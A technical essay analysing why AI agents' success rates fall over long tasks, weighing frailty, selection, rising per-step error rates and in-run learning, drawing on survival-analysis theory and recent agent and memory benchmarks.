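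More runs would not help distinguish these explanations. Zhao proves that if end-of-task results are compatible with the prefix assumption, no method that uses only those results can detect that the assumption is false. An analyst would also need to know whether each run was still on track partway through.

There is some evidence that the distribution of difficulty varies with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which suggests that the mix of tasks changes with length. This may matter less for leading models. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve nearly coincides with METR's for the strongest AIs. When Zhao leaves out tasks shorter than eight minutes, nine of ten leading models in the newer release and four of five in the older one still have intervals above k = 1.

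### Differences between runs of one task

Repeated runs of the same task remove the effect of task-level frailty, because that frailty is the same in every run. Run-level frailty, such as the lasting effect of a bad plan made in the first minute, still differs between runs and affects the estimate of k.

If each run has its own frailty W, independent of the other runs, in addition to the task's frailty Z, then a run survives to time t with probability exp(−WZ(t/s)^k). The success probability on the task is the average of this over W.

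The algebra is simplest if W follows a *positive stable* distribution, a heavy-tailed family with an index α between 0 and 1. A lower α means larger differences between runs, and at α = 1 all runs are alike. For this family, the average of exp(−Wu) is exp(−u^α), so the task's success probability is

p = exp(−Z^α (t/s)^(αk))

This has the same form as before, with Z^α in place of Z and αk in place of k. The argument for pairs of runs then gives

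m₂(t) = S(2^(1/(αk)) t)

The method therefore returns αk, which is lower than k. If α is 0.5 and each run has a rising hazard with k = 2, the estimate will be 1, which would indicate a constant hazard. If α is 0.8 and each run has a constant hazard (k = 1), the estimate will be 0.8, which would indicate a falling hazard. With β = 0.8, pass² at the 50% horizon would then be 0.333 instead of 0.365.

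Running each task more times would not fix this. For r runs, the factor is r^(1/(αk)), so α and k always appear as a product, and the data can identify only αk.

Other distributions of W give a more complicated formula, but the bias is in the same direction. Whenever runs differ, passing two separate runs is less likely than passing a single run with double the risk, because both runs have to be sufficiently robust instead of just one. This lowers pass², widens the gap between the two curves and makes k look smaller.

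A case with no task-level frailty shows this. Suppose all tasks are equally hard per minute and every run has a constant hazard, but the runs' frailties follow a gamma distribution with a variance of 1. The success curve is then 1/(1 + λt). At the 50% horizon, two runs both succeed 25% of the time, and the success curve falls to 25% at three times that horizon. Setting 2^(1/k) equal to 3 gives k = 0.63, although the true value is 1.

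If repeated runs had given a k below 1, the hazard might therefore still have been constant or rising in every run. Zhao's estimates above 1 avoid this problem because run-level frailty can only have lowered them. The bias may also be modest. If α were 0.6, the most fragile tenth of runs would have at least 50 times the hazard of the most robust tenth. That is a very large difference for runs of one agent on one task, so α is probably closer to 1, but nobody has measured it.

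In a long business simulation, every run has the same task, so repeated runs have no task differences to remove. The chance that two independent runs both last until day t is S(t)², however much the runs differ in frailty. Pass² therefore gives no information beyond the pooled survival curve, and the method returns the pooled shape κ. To separate run-level frailty from within-run change, researchers need more than one observation from each run, such as a record of its errors at every step or, as in a theorem by the economist Bo Honoré, several failure times.

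## What happens to the error rate when every step is checked?

In most experiments that check every step, models make errors more often as a task goes on, whereas Hamilton and Ord inferred the opposite from METR's curves. Models can also do worse on the same opening steps when the task is longer, which contradicts the prefix assumption. Most of this evidence comes from small models doing simple, artificial tasks.

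### Why end-of-task results hide the problem

Suppose an agent completes 87% of 24-step tasks and 20% of 48-step tasks. Under the prefix assumption, the first half of a 48-step task is as hard as a 24-step task on its own, so 87% of runs on the longer tasks were still correct at step 24. But the early steps may be harder in a longer task, in which case perhaps only 72% were. The pass-or-fail results are the same in both cases because they don't record whether a run was correct at step 24.

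To prove that pass-or-fail results can hide such a difference, Zhao draws a single survival curve through the success rates. This is always possible if an agent's chance of success falls as a task gets longer, and here the curve passes through 87% at step 24 and 20% at step 48. A model in which every short task is the beginning of a longer one then fits the results exactly, whatever happened on the early steps.

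A few violations of the assumption can be detected. A survival curve can never rise, so a higher success rate on longer tasks would refute the assumption. Repeated runs can expose some other violations. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the rest, but has a 50% chance on every 48-step task. The average success rate is 50% at both lengths, so if no task gets easier as it gets longer, each task's success rate must stay the same. But two runs would both succeed on half of the short tasks and only a quarter of the long ones, which shows that the rates did change. When longer tasks make their early steps harder, though, the success curve usually just gets steeper, which doesn't reveal the violation.

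### The same 24 steps in a longer task

To test the assumption, Zhao needed tasks with checkable steps, where the short version is literally the beginning of the long one. Chained arithmetic meets both conditions. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, a and b, and the model works out each value from the one before:

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Every correct value is a single digit. A 24-step task has the same starting number and coefficients as the first half of its 48-step version. Each of the four preregistered experiments used 100 new tasks, and the model attempted each task eight times at each length.

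Three of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned on. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, but only 573 of 800 did when it had 48. The longer version did worse on 65 of the 100 tasks, better on 17 and equally well on 18. If length made no difference, the longer version would be as likely to do better on a task as worse, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

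| Experiment | Steps compared | Task lengths | Drop in runs still correct, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown by cause, Qwen3-8B | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
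| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | first 48 | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The last experiment used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It needed longer tasks because, in a 48-step trial, every run got the first 24 steps right.

With Qwen3-8B's recommended settings, extending the task from 24 to 48 steps increased errors mostly late in the first 24 steps. There was no difference by step 6 and a gap of only 2 points by step 18. Among runs with no earlier error, 1.8% made an error on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

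A 48-step task has longer lists in the prompt than a 24-step task and requires the model to produce more values. To separate these two effects, Zhao also gave the model lists of 48 coefficients but asked for only the first 24 values. On Qwen3-8B, the score fell 11.5 points with the longer lists alone, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. It fell another 1.3 points when the model had to produce more values, which could easily be chance. The instruction to stop after 24 values seemed to help slightly, which is why the total drop was only 9.5 points.

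On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 points, about half of the total drop, and asking for more values accounted for 11.4 points. In 69 of the 800 longest runs, this model gave no readable answer, which counts as a failure. Even if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the drop would still be at least 22.8 points.

A model may be more likely to pick the wrong entry from a longer list. But Qwen3-8B also wrote 42% more text when the lists were longer, so the extra reasoning may have caused the errors. Of the 1,066 first errors that Zhao examined, 727 could have come from using a coefficient one or two places away from the right one. However, 402 could have come from using a coefficient five or six places away, so many of the 727 matches are probably coincidences.

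A benchmark could support a similar test even if each task came in only one length. It would need short and long tasks with comparable beginnings, and a record of whether each run was still correct at a fixed step. When Zhao randomly discarded one length of every task, the difference remained significant in all 200 splits of the replication and in 76% of the splits of the third experiment.

### Do errors come faster in the second half?

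Comparing two points in the same runs does not require the prefix assumption. If a run's hazard never rises, its second 24 steps add no more risk than its first 24. The chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For example, if 80% of runs of a task are correct through step 24, at least 64% should be correct through step 48.

Zhao compared the share of runs that were correct through step 48 with the share of pairs in which both runs were correct through step 24. On Qwen3-8B, the first figure was 50 to 63 percentage points lower than the second. On gpt-oss-20b, using steps 96 and 48 instead, it was 13 points lower.

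Frailty cannot explain these shortfalls, because it raises the share of runs that finish. If some runs are robust throughout, a run that survives the first half is more likely than average to survive the second. So on at least some tasks, runs accumulated risk faster in the second half. The check does not show that the hazard rose at every step, or on most tasks.

The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, the error rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% per block of six steps, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task. The new task had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, and either change could have lowered the error rate.

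In the replication with the pilot's settings, comparing the end-of-task results of repeated runs across the two lengths gave a k of 5.2. Applying the same method at successive steps of the 48-step runs gave 3.6. The hazard rises by either measure, but the end-of-task results exaggerate the rise because they include the extra difficulty of longer tasks. METR's data could have the same bias.

The experiments cover two small models and one kind of task. The task is not agentic, since the model uses no tools and gets no feedback that could help it notice a mistake. The size of the effects is uncertain, because under the same settings the error rate on steps 19 to 24 of a short task was 1.8% in one set of tasks and 5.4% in another. Zhao fixed the main analyses in advance but did not deposit the plans with an outside registry.

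### Crowded prompts and long answers

Steps can also become harder when they are combined with unrelated ones. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several in one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it had to answer ten of these questions together from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When the test included all the GPQA-Diamond questions, with six to a prompt, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

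Li and colleagues attribute the errors to a limited budget for reasoning. In the median case, the reasoning per question shrank in proportion to n^(−0.54), where n is the number of questions. With ten questions, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The effect is worst for questions that normally need long reasoning.

For any one model, mostly the same questions failed at different group sizes, with a correlation of 0.81. Across models, the correlation was only 0.24. This is a problem for the frailty model behind k, which gives each task the same multiplier at every length, because all the questions seemed safe when asked alone and some were likely to fail only when the prompt contained many others.

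The budget explanation fits some of Zhao's results but not others. In one version of the arithmetic task, every step was a separate sum with its own numbers written out. As the number of sums doubled from 24 to 48, Qwen3-8B wrote less per sum (48 tokens instead of 54), and the share of runs with the first 24 correct fell by 3.6 percentage points. In the chained version, it wrote more per step (195 tokens instead of 144) and still did worse.

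*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that repeat one operation many times. The models shifted each letter of a string along the alphabet, added long numbers, or multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. There were usually 100 problems at each problem length, and an answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

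Success stayed nearly perfect on short problems and then dropped sharply. Across 19 combinations of model and task, the problem length at which success fell below 50% ranged from 7 to 344. In all 19, the drop was steeper than a constant error rate would produce. In 14 of them, the best fit was a stretched exponential, or Weibull curve, with a shape parameter above 1. Frailty can only flatten a success curve, so it cannot have caused the steeper drop.

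However, Hou and colleagues scored only whole answers. They conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but their results would look the same if every step were more likely to go wrong in a longer problem. Each prompt also contained ten problems, and this crowding may have contributed to the results.

Splitting the work let Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply longer strings. The length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and to 155 with three. If each operation carried a fixed risk, splitting would not help, because the total number of operations stays the same. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it had to put the pieces back together.

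### When errors breed errors

A mistake can make the next one more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong.

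Checking every step removes the selection effect because every run stays in the count after its first error. If runs had different but constant error rates, their average accuracy would stay level from turn to turn. It fell, so the error rate must have risen within at least some runs.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text matters. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but more errors in the history made them less accurate too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning.

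Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, even when every previous answer was wrong. Since today's leading agents generally use models that reason, the effect may matter less for them. It also seems unlikely to explain Zhao's results, because Qwen3-8B had reasoning turned on and each run was counted only up to its first wrong value.

Something similar may happen in agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that earlier mistakes had contributed to later ones in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). These judgments are subjective, and the sample contained no runs that recovered from a mistake and succeeded.

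Self-conditioning, in which one error makes later errors more likely, differs from frailty in when runs become unequal. Under frailty, some runs are more fragile from the start, and an early error is a sign of that fragility. Self-conditioning can occur even if all runs begin alike, because the first error, which may be pure bad luck, makes a run more fragile than the rest. Selection can then act on that difference if failure means a final collapse. But self-conditioning cannot affect the hazard if failure means the first error, because it starts only after that error.

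In ordinary records, differences between runs are easy to confuse with harm done by earlier errors. Suppose half of all runs have a 1% chance of an error at every step, the other half have a 10% chance, and an error doesn't affect later steps. Runs with an error at the first step then have a 9.2% chance of another at the second, compared with 5.3% for the rest. The gap arises only because runs with an error at the first step are more likely to come from the 10% group.

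*The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that GPT-5 succeeded in 90.9% of runs without an execution error and 61.5% of runs with one on ReTool, a set of mathematics problems that a model solves by running code. The errors may have caused some of the failures, but harder problems would also produce more errors and more failures. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting errors into runs' histories, which let them choose which runs had errors.

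### A ledger with 400 entries

Different parts of a task can have different hazards. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, on 20 ledgers of 400 records each. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or report that it had seen the code before. Serval scored each part separately.

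The hazard of errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 (7 errors in 3,713 steps) to 1.1% afterwards (12 in 1,063). A second machine gave almost the same result. Errors in copying and adding stayed at about 0.4% per step, although a modest increase is possible. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

This rise may have occurred because recognising duplicates gets harder as the ledger grows, not because the model deteriorated. A code from 300 records ago can only reappear late in the run. Among codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it mistook a new code for an old one once in the first half and 39 times in the second, when there were many more old codes to confuse it with. A business agent's hazard could rise for the same reason as its list of suppliers and orders grows.

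Earlier errors do not seem to explain the rise. Among steps with no previous error of any kind, Serval counted 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it. That is still a large increase, but it is based on only eight errors.

In another test, Serval added 10 to the count at one point in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. Without this correction, Sinha and colleagues would score every later count as correct, because the model kept adding one. A mistake can therefore last without causing new ones. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar danger in conversations, where later replies can all be consistent with an early wrong answer and show no sign of trouble. A false note in a business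 agent's memory could persist in the same way, or it could also make new mistakes more likely.

The larger Qwen3-32B's results look more like frailty. It made its first error of any kind within 25 steps on five ledgers and made no errors on six. A constant hazard that left six of the 20 ledgers error-free would be expected to produce only one or two such early failures. The model always chose its most likely next token, and in Serval's repeat tests, runs of the same ledger differed by at most one error. Any frailty would therefore come from differences between ledgers, not chance differences between runs. With only 20 ledgers, the pattern needs replication.

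### What is known about frontier models?

Nobody seems to have published comparable step-by-step records for the leading agents of late 2026. One reason is that it is hard to tell where a long, realistic run went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models as judges of other agents' runs. On long software-engineering runs, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of cases. On runs in a computer terminal, the best judge, GPT-5.5, did so in 32.3%.

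The studies that look inside agent runs mostly use older models. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), the Gemini 2.5 models planned best early in a run, while GPT-5 planned best in the middle. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but accuracy would fall even with a constant hazard, because the average includes steps after the first error. The agents rarely recovered from an error, so more and more runs would have gone wrong by the later steps.

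In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) provide the closest thing to step-level data on recent frontier models. They asked models to edit a document and then reverse the edit, ten times in a row, and measured how much of the original remained after each round trip. The documents came from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

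| Model | Lost in the first five round trips | Share of the remainder lost in the next five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 10% |

The rate of loss fell by half or more, probably because fragile documents lost much of their content early, while sturdy ones, such as Python code, lost very little. Each document also had only five to ten different edits, so later round trips often repeated earlier ones, which may already have done their damage. The model could not have improved with practice, because every edit took place in a new conversation with no memory of the previous ones.

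## Do agents learn during a long run?

Agents can improve with experience even when their model's weights don't change as they work. In comparisons from 2026, agents that kept a record of earlier tasks usually did better than the same agents without one. But these records can go wrong as they grow, and nobody seems to have shown that learning lowers an agent's hazard over a long business simulation.

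### Three explanations for one curve

Learning here means that a run's own hazard falls because of something the agent has found out or written down. Suppose a vending agent notes that one supplier always delivers late and stops trying to restock too early. Its later deliveries are then less likely to cause a failure, and deleting the note should raise the risk again.

A run can also become safer without any learning, by reaching a safe state. Once a company has built up a large cash reserve, it can survive mistakes that would have bankrupted it earlier, even if the agent makes just as many. Picking a reliable supplier by luck can also make a run safer. The pooled hazard can fall even when no individual run changes, because the fragile runs drop out.

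All three can produce exactly the same survival curve, such as S(t) = ½ + ½ exp(−0.10t) for the earlier pool in which half the runs never fail. The pooled hazard for that curve falls from 5% a day to 2.7% by day 10.

| Explanation | Daily hazards at the start | Daily hazards on day 10, among runs still going |
|---|---|---|
| Every run learns | 5% for all runs | 2.7% for all runs |
| Some runs reach a safe state | 5% for all runs | 5% for 54% of runs, zero for 46% |
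| No run changes | 10% for half the runs, zero for half | 10% for 27% of runs, zero for 73% |

If every run learns, each run's hazard must follow 0.10/(1 + exp(0.10t)), with t in days. In the safe-state case, exposed runs fail at a rate of 5% a day and become permanently safe at the same rate. They therefore leave the exposed state at a rate of 10% a day, half of them by failing, which gives the same curve as a pool where half the runs were always safe. All three explanations predict the same distribution of failure times, so even a million failure times would not be enough to distinguish them.

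### The same agent with and without its experience

The best evidence of learning comes from giving an agent the same tasks with and without its earlier experience. Both averages include every task, so neither can improve just because failures have dropped out.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with sequences of related tasks in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so remembering what the columns mean helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge goes out of date.

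Asawa and colleagues measure learning as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, gained an average of 25.4%. It clearly learned to forecast sales and map radio channels, but gained little in poker, in a software codebase or in studies of disease outbreaks. On the database questions, at least, experience improved its reliability as well as its average score. Its score often dropped to zero without experience but stayed above a certain level with it.

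When the models had to rely on their own notes instead of the full history, the gain fell from 25.4% to 18.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.1% to 7.8% for GPT-5.4. This matters for simulations such as CEO-Bench, which regularly clear the conversation and leave the agent only its own files.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent kept earlier attempts and their results in its prompt. The researchers scored each task before the agent had any experience of it, so any gain had to come from other tasks. These are the results for the best method that left the model's weights frozen, which kept only successful attempts:

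| Environment | Success without experience | Success with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a Python library | 13.4% | 33.4% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Measurements in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 32.7% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% |

Experience helped in every environment and in all five task orders. However, the agent made 16 attempts at a time on each task and learned how each had turned out, whereas an agent running a business gets one ungraded attempt. The agent in the study could therefore keep a success that a single attempt would often have missed.

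The kinds of failure also changed with experience. Far fewer attempts ended without an answer, but wrong answers became more common in the Python and database environments. On the database tasks, the agent increasingly submitted its correction without first running a query to test it.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work for a company that makes memory software, gave agents 97 banking customer-service tasks, four times each (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Without memory, it passed 22 on the first attempt and did not improve. Mistral Large went from 9 to 23 with corrections, and from 5 to 14 when it was told only whether it had passed.

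These agents learned to handle tasks they had tried before, but showed little sign of learning banking in general. They succeeded on first attempts about as often as they did without memory, even though the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks by the time the last ones came up.

Tablan and colleagues also measured reliability, the chance that an agent passes a task again after passing it once. Sonnet 5's reliability was 83% with memory and 70% without it, so memory added about 13 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 26). The version without memory could not learn between attempts, and it passed only 25% of attempts overall. Its reliability was higher than that because of a selection effect, since the tasks it had passed once were easier for it.

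### What happens inside a single run

The files an agent writes can show what it has found out during a run. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) follows an agent through puzzle games that come without instructions. Each game has several levels, and the agent keeps only its files and a log of past moves from one turn to the next.

In one game, the agent wrote a program to simulate level 5, then revised it for level 6, keeping the five functions that described the game's rules and replacing the four that described the old level. It had apparently worked out which facts would still hold. But an earlier version of the agent cleared the first level of one game on the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second because it relied on the same theory. The worst mistakes came from numbers that were correct on one level and wrong on the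 next. All the agents in the study had files, so the study doesn't show how much the files helped.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' notes in a year-long simulation of a start-up. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a notepad. With about a third of the clients, the work grows after the agent accepts a job, until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. Claude Opus 4.6 typically identified these clients by about turn 25, wrote their names down and mostly avoided them afterwards. In one simulated August, it took a job from a client it had already blacklisted, but it didn't go bankrupt in any of its three runs.

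An agent may not follow a lesson it has written down. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a rule to take one job at a time, and on turn 8 it accepted four. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs. He et al. found that notepad use was the best predictor of success, but this is a comparison between models, and more capable models may both write more notes and make better decisions.

In the same simulation, an agent can also reach a safe position without learning much. Each completed job builds trust with the client, and trust can cut the work on later jobs by up to half, so an agent that happens to settle on good clients early has an easier year. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run and repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted 12 jobs from bad clients and failed all of them, but it never went bankrupt because it earned enough elsewhere to cover the losses.

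In an even clearer example, CEO-Bench included a company run by fixed rules that Chen and colleagues had tuned in advance. It finished with $15.8 million, more than any language model, without learning anything new about its customers. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 built up a cash reserve, became more passive and lost all its customers partway through, but still finished with $2.4 million. The cash reserve would be enough to explain any fall in its risk of bankruptcy.

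### When experience makes agents worse

Agents often condense their experience into short lessons and rewrite these as they work. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. Across ten runs, its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of writing lessons and 38.5% after ten rounds. The agent had the correct solutions when it wrote the lessons, so errors in the source material cannot explain the decline. After ten rounds, it did not solve 13 of the 33 puzzles in any of the ten runs.

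Newer agents with full control of their memory improved at first and then got worse:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Choosing the best point on a noisy curve exaggerates both the rise before it and the fall after it. Still, only Sonnet 5 ended above its score without memory. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the original records worked better than constantly rewriting them. Agents that were free to keep the originals were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything.

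An agent can also apply a sound lesson to the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair several kinds of faulty code. When it used each lesson only for the kind of repair it came from, its average score was 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory and 0.063 higher than that of an agent that applied all its lessons to every repair. The agent that applied all its lessons therefore did slightly worse than the one that never updated its memory.

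Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduced AgingBench, a test of how agents' memories decline over 50 to 200 sessions. It covers ten memory systems and more than 400 runs. During the sessions, a simulated user mentions facts such as budgets, suppliers or project decisions, and the agent later has to recall them. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of ageing:

- Compression loses details when the agent shortens or rewrites its memory.
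- Interference occurs when similar entries crowd out the right one, although it is still stored.
- Revision errors occur when a fact has changed and the agent gives an old version.
- Maintenance losses follow an operational change, such as a new model taking over the memory.

The results depend heavily on how the agent stores its memory. These are the losses by session 50 for three systems using the model gpt-6-luna:

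| Type of ageing | Search over the full history | Notes managed by the agent | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression: facts missing from memory | 0% | 9% | 56% |
| Interference: drop in accuracy on stored facts, in percentage points | 37 | 3 | 21 |
| Revision: changed facts answered with another version | 54% | 6% | 13% |
| Maintenance: extra facts lost after a change of model, in percentage points | 0 | 18 | 24 |

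An agent that searches its full history keeps every fact but often retrieves the wrong one. A summary prevents some of these errors by discarding more than half of the facts. Ageing isn't inevitable, though, since none of the four losses was above 4% when Claude Haiku 5.5 managed its own notes.

AgingBench measures recall, not the hazard of a business failing. An agent with no memory could not answer these questions at all, so the decline does not mean that having experience is worse than having none. But an agent that relies on an old price when ordering stock may lose money without noticing. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as writing an email to the user's gym, most of the failed replies still looked complete.

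### Does success come from overcoming problems?

Hamilton took the falling hazard in METR's data as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems along the way. This is plausible, since an agent that works out how to install a missing program won't face the same obstacle an hour later. But METR's data can't confirm this, because they record only whether each run passed.

The risk of failure can also drop because the hardest part of a task came first, even if the agent learned nothing that helps with the rest. Evidence for Hamilton's idea would have to come from runs in which the agent meets the same kind of problem several times. If the idea is right, the agent should handle the problem better on later occasions, and lose that improvement if it loses what it has learned.

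The analysis would have to allow for selection too. Only runs that survive a problem can meet it again, and those runs may have been better from the start. Suppose 80% of runs survive their first late delivery and 90% of the survivors survive their second. The failure rate has halved, from 20% to 10%, but this could happen even if no agent learned to handle late deliveries.

Parts of the process that Hamilton describes do occur. As the agent gained experience in the app tasks that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, it looked up instructions less and succeeded more often. Opus 4.6 discovered which clients to avoid and then mostly avoided them. But no study connects such discoveries to a lower risk of failure later in the same run. In most experiments that check every step, errors instead become more frequent as a task goes on.

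### Learning and selection together

When learning and selection occur together, the pooled hazard falls by more than learning alone would cause. Suppose frailty follows a gamma distribution with a variance of 1, and a run of average frailty starts with a hazard of 1% a day. If learning steadily halves every run's hazard over 100 days, the pooled hazard falls by 71%, because the more fragile runs also tend to fail earlier and leave the pool.

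Selection can also hide deterioration completely. With gamma frailty of variance σ², the pooled hazard stays at a constant level c if the baseline hazard rises as

h₀(t) = c × exp(σ²ct)

With c = 1% a day and σ² = 1, each run's hazard doubles every 69 days. The average frailty of the surviving runs halves over the same period, so the pooled hazard stays constant. An analyst would see a perfect exponential curve and might conclude that the agents neither learn nor get worse. When runs differ less, this effect can hide only slower deterioration. With σ² = 0.25, each run's hazard would double every 277 days.

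A test of professional work may show this pattern. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks with five levels each. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system cleared 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. A constant 75% chance of passing each level reached would give about the same completion rate and clear about 45% of all levels, so the results are close to a constant pooled hazard.

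Yet the tasks that an agent takes to level five probably suit it best, so selection alone should raise the pass rate from level to level. If the rate really was flat, something must have offset that rise. The later assignments may have been harder by design, or the agent may have performed worse as its history grew, and the two percentages cannot show which.

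## What experiment would separate selection from learning in a long simulation?

One failure time per run is not enough to tell frailty from within-run change. Liu argues that more runs do not help, because each one adds another unknown hazard along with its failure time. Researchers can avoid this problem with software agents, though not with patients, by saving a run's complete state and restarting many copies from the same point.

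### What statistics offers

Economists have the same problem with unemployment. If people who have been out of work for a year rarely find jobs, long unemployment may have hurt their chances, or the most employable people may have left the pool first. Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that the two effects cannot be told apart. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that they can if the analyst also measures something that affects the hazard, called a covariate. Their model adds one factor to the earlier frailty formula:

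hazard of a run = Z × φ(x) × h₀(t)

where φ(x) is the effect of the covariate x.

Suppose a random half of the runs get unreliable suppliers, which doubles the hazard of each run in that half. As in the earlier comparison of agents A and B, the ratio between the two groups' hazards starts at two, then shrinks if runs differ in frailty and stays at two if they don't.

This works only if the covariate is unrelated to frailty, which random assignment ensures, and multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout the run. The average frailty must also be finite. Heckman and Singer (1984), in *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model*, give alternative conditions, including some for analysts without covariates who know the general form of the baseline. For agents, the constant factor is the condition most likely to fail, because they may learn to cope with unreliable suppliers. The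 hazard ratio would then shrink even without frailty.

Changing the conditions partway through a run helps separate selection from learning. Heckman and Taber's *Econometric Mixture Models and More General Models for Unobservables in Duration Analysis* (1994) describes a theorem by Bo Honoré in which the covariate switches at a known time and the average frailty no longer has to be finite. In the earlier pool, half the runs have a hazard of 10% a day and half 1%. If bad suppliers double both hazards for the first ten days only, the survivors then have an average hazard of 2.3% a day, compared with 3.6% for runs with normal suppliers. If all runs were alike and their hazard depended only on the date and the current suppliers, the two groups would have the same hazard from day 10. However, an agent could also learn something from a hard start or be left short of cash, and either could change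 its later hazard.

The other solution is to observe several failures of the same unit. *Duration Models* (Van den Berg, 2000) describes such data as independent draws from one individual's distribution. Fragile units tend to have several short times and robust units several long ones, so the resemblance between a unit's times shows how much units differ. *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells* (Honoré, 1993) proves that two times per unit are enough, without covariates or any condition on the average or extremes of frailty. The proof requires that a unit's frailty be the same both times and that the length of the first period not affect the second.

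### Restarting copies of a saved run

Two copies of one saved run fit Honoré's conditions well. Neither copy can affect the other, and they share everything the run had built up before the snapshot, whereas ordinary repeated runs share only the task.

Researchers would save every run on day 10 and let the originals continue. For each run that reached day 60, they would then start several copies from the day-10 snapshot and run them for 20 days. The copies need new random numbers for both the agent's text and the simulated market. Otherwise they would repeat some of the luck that carried the original to day 60.

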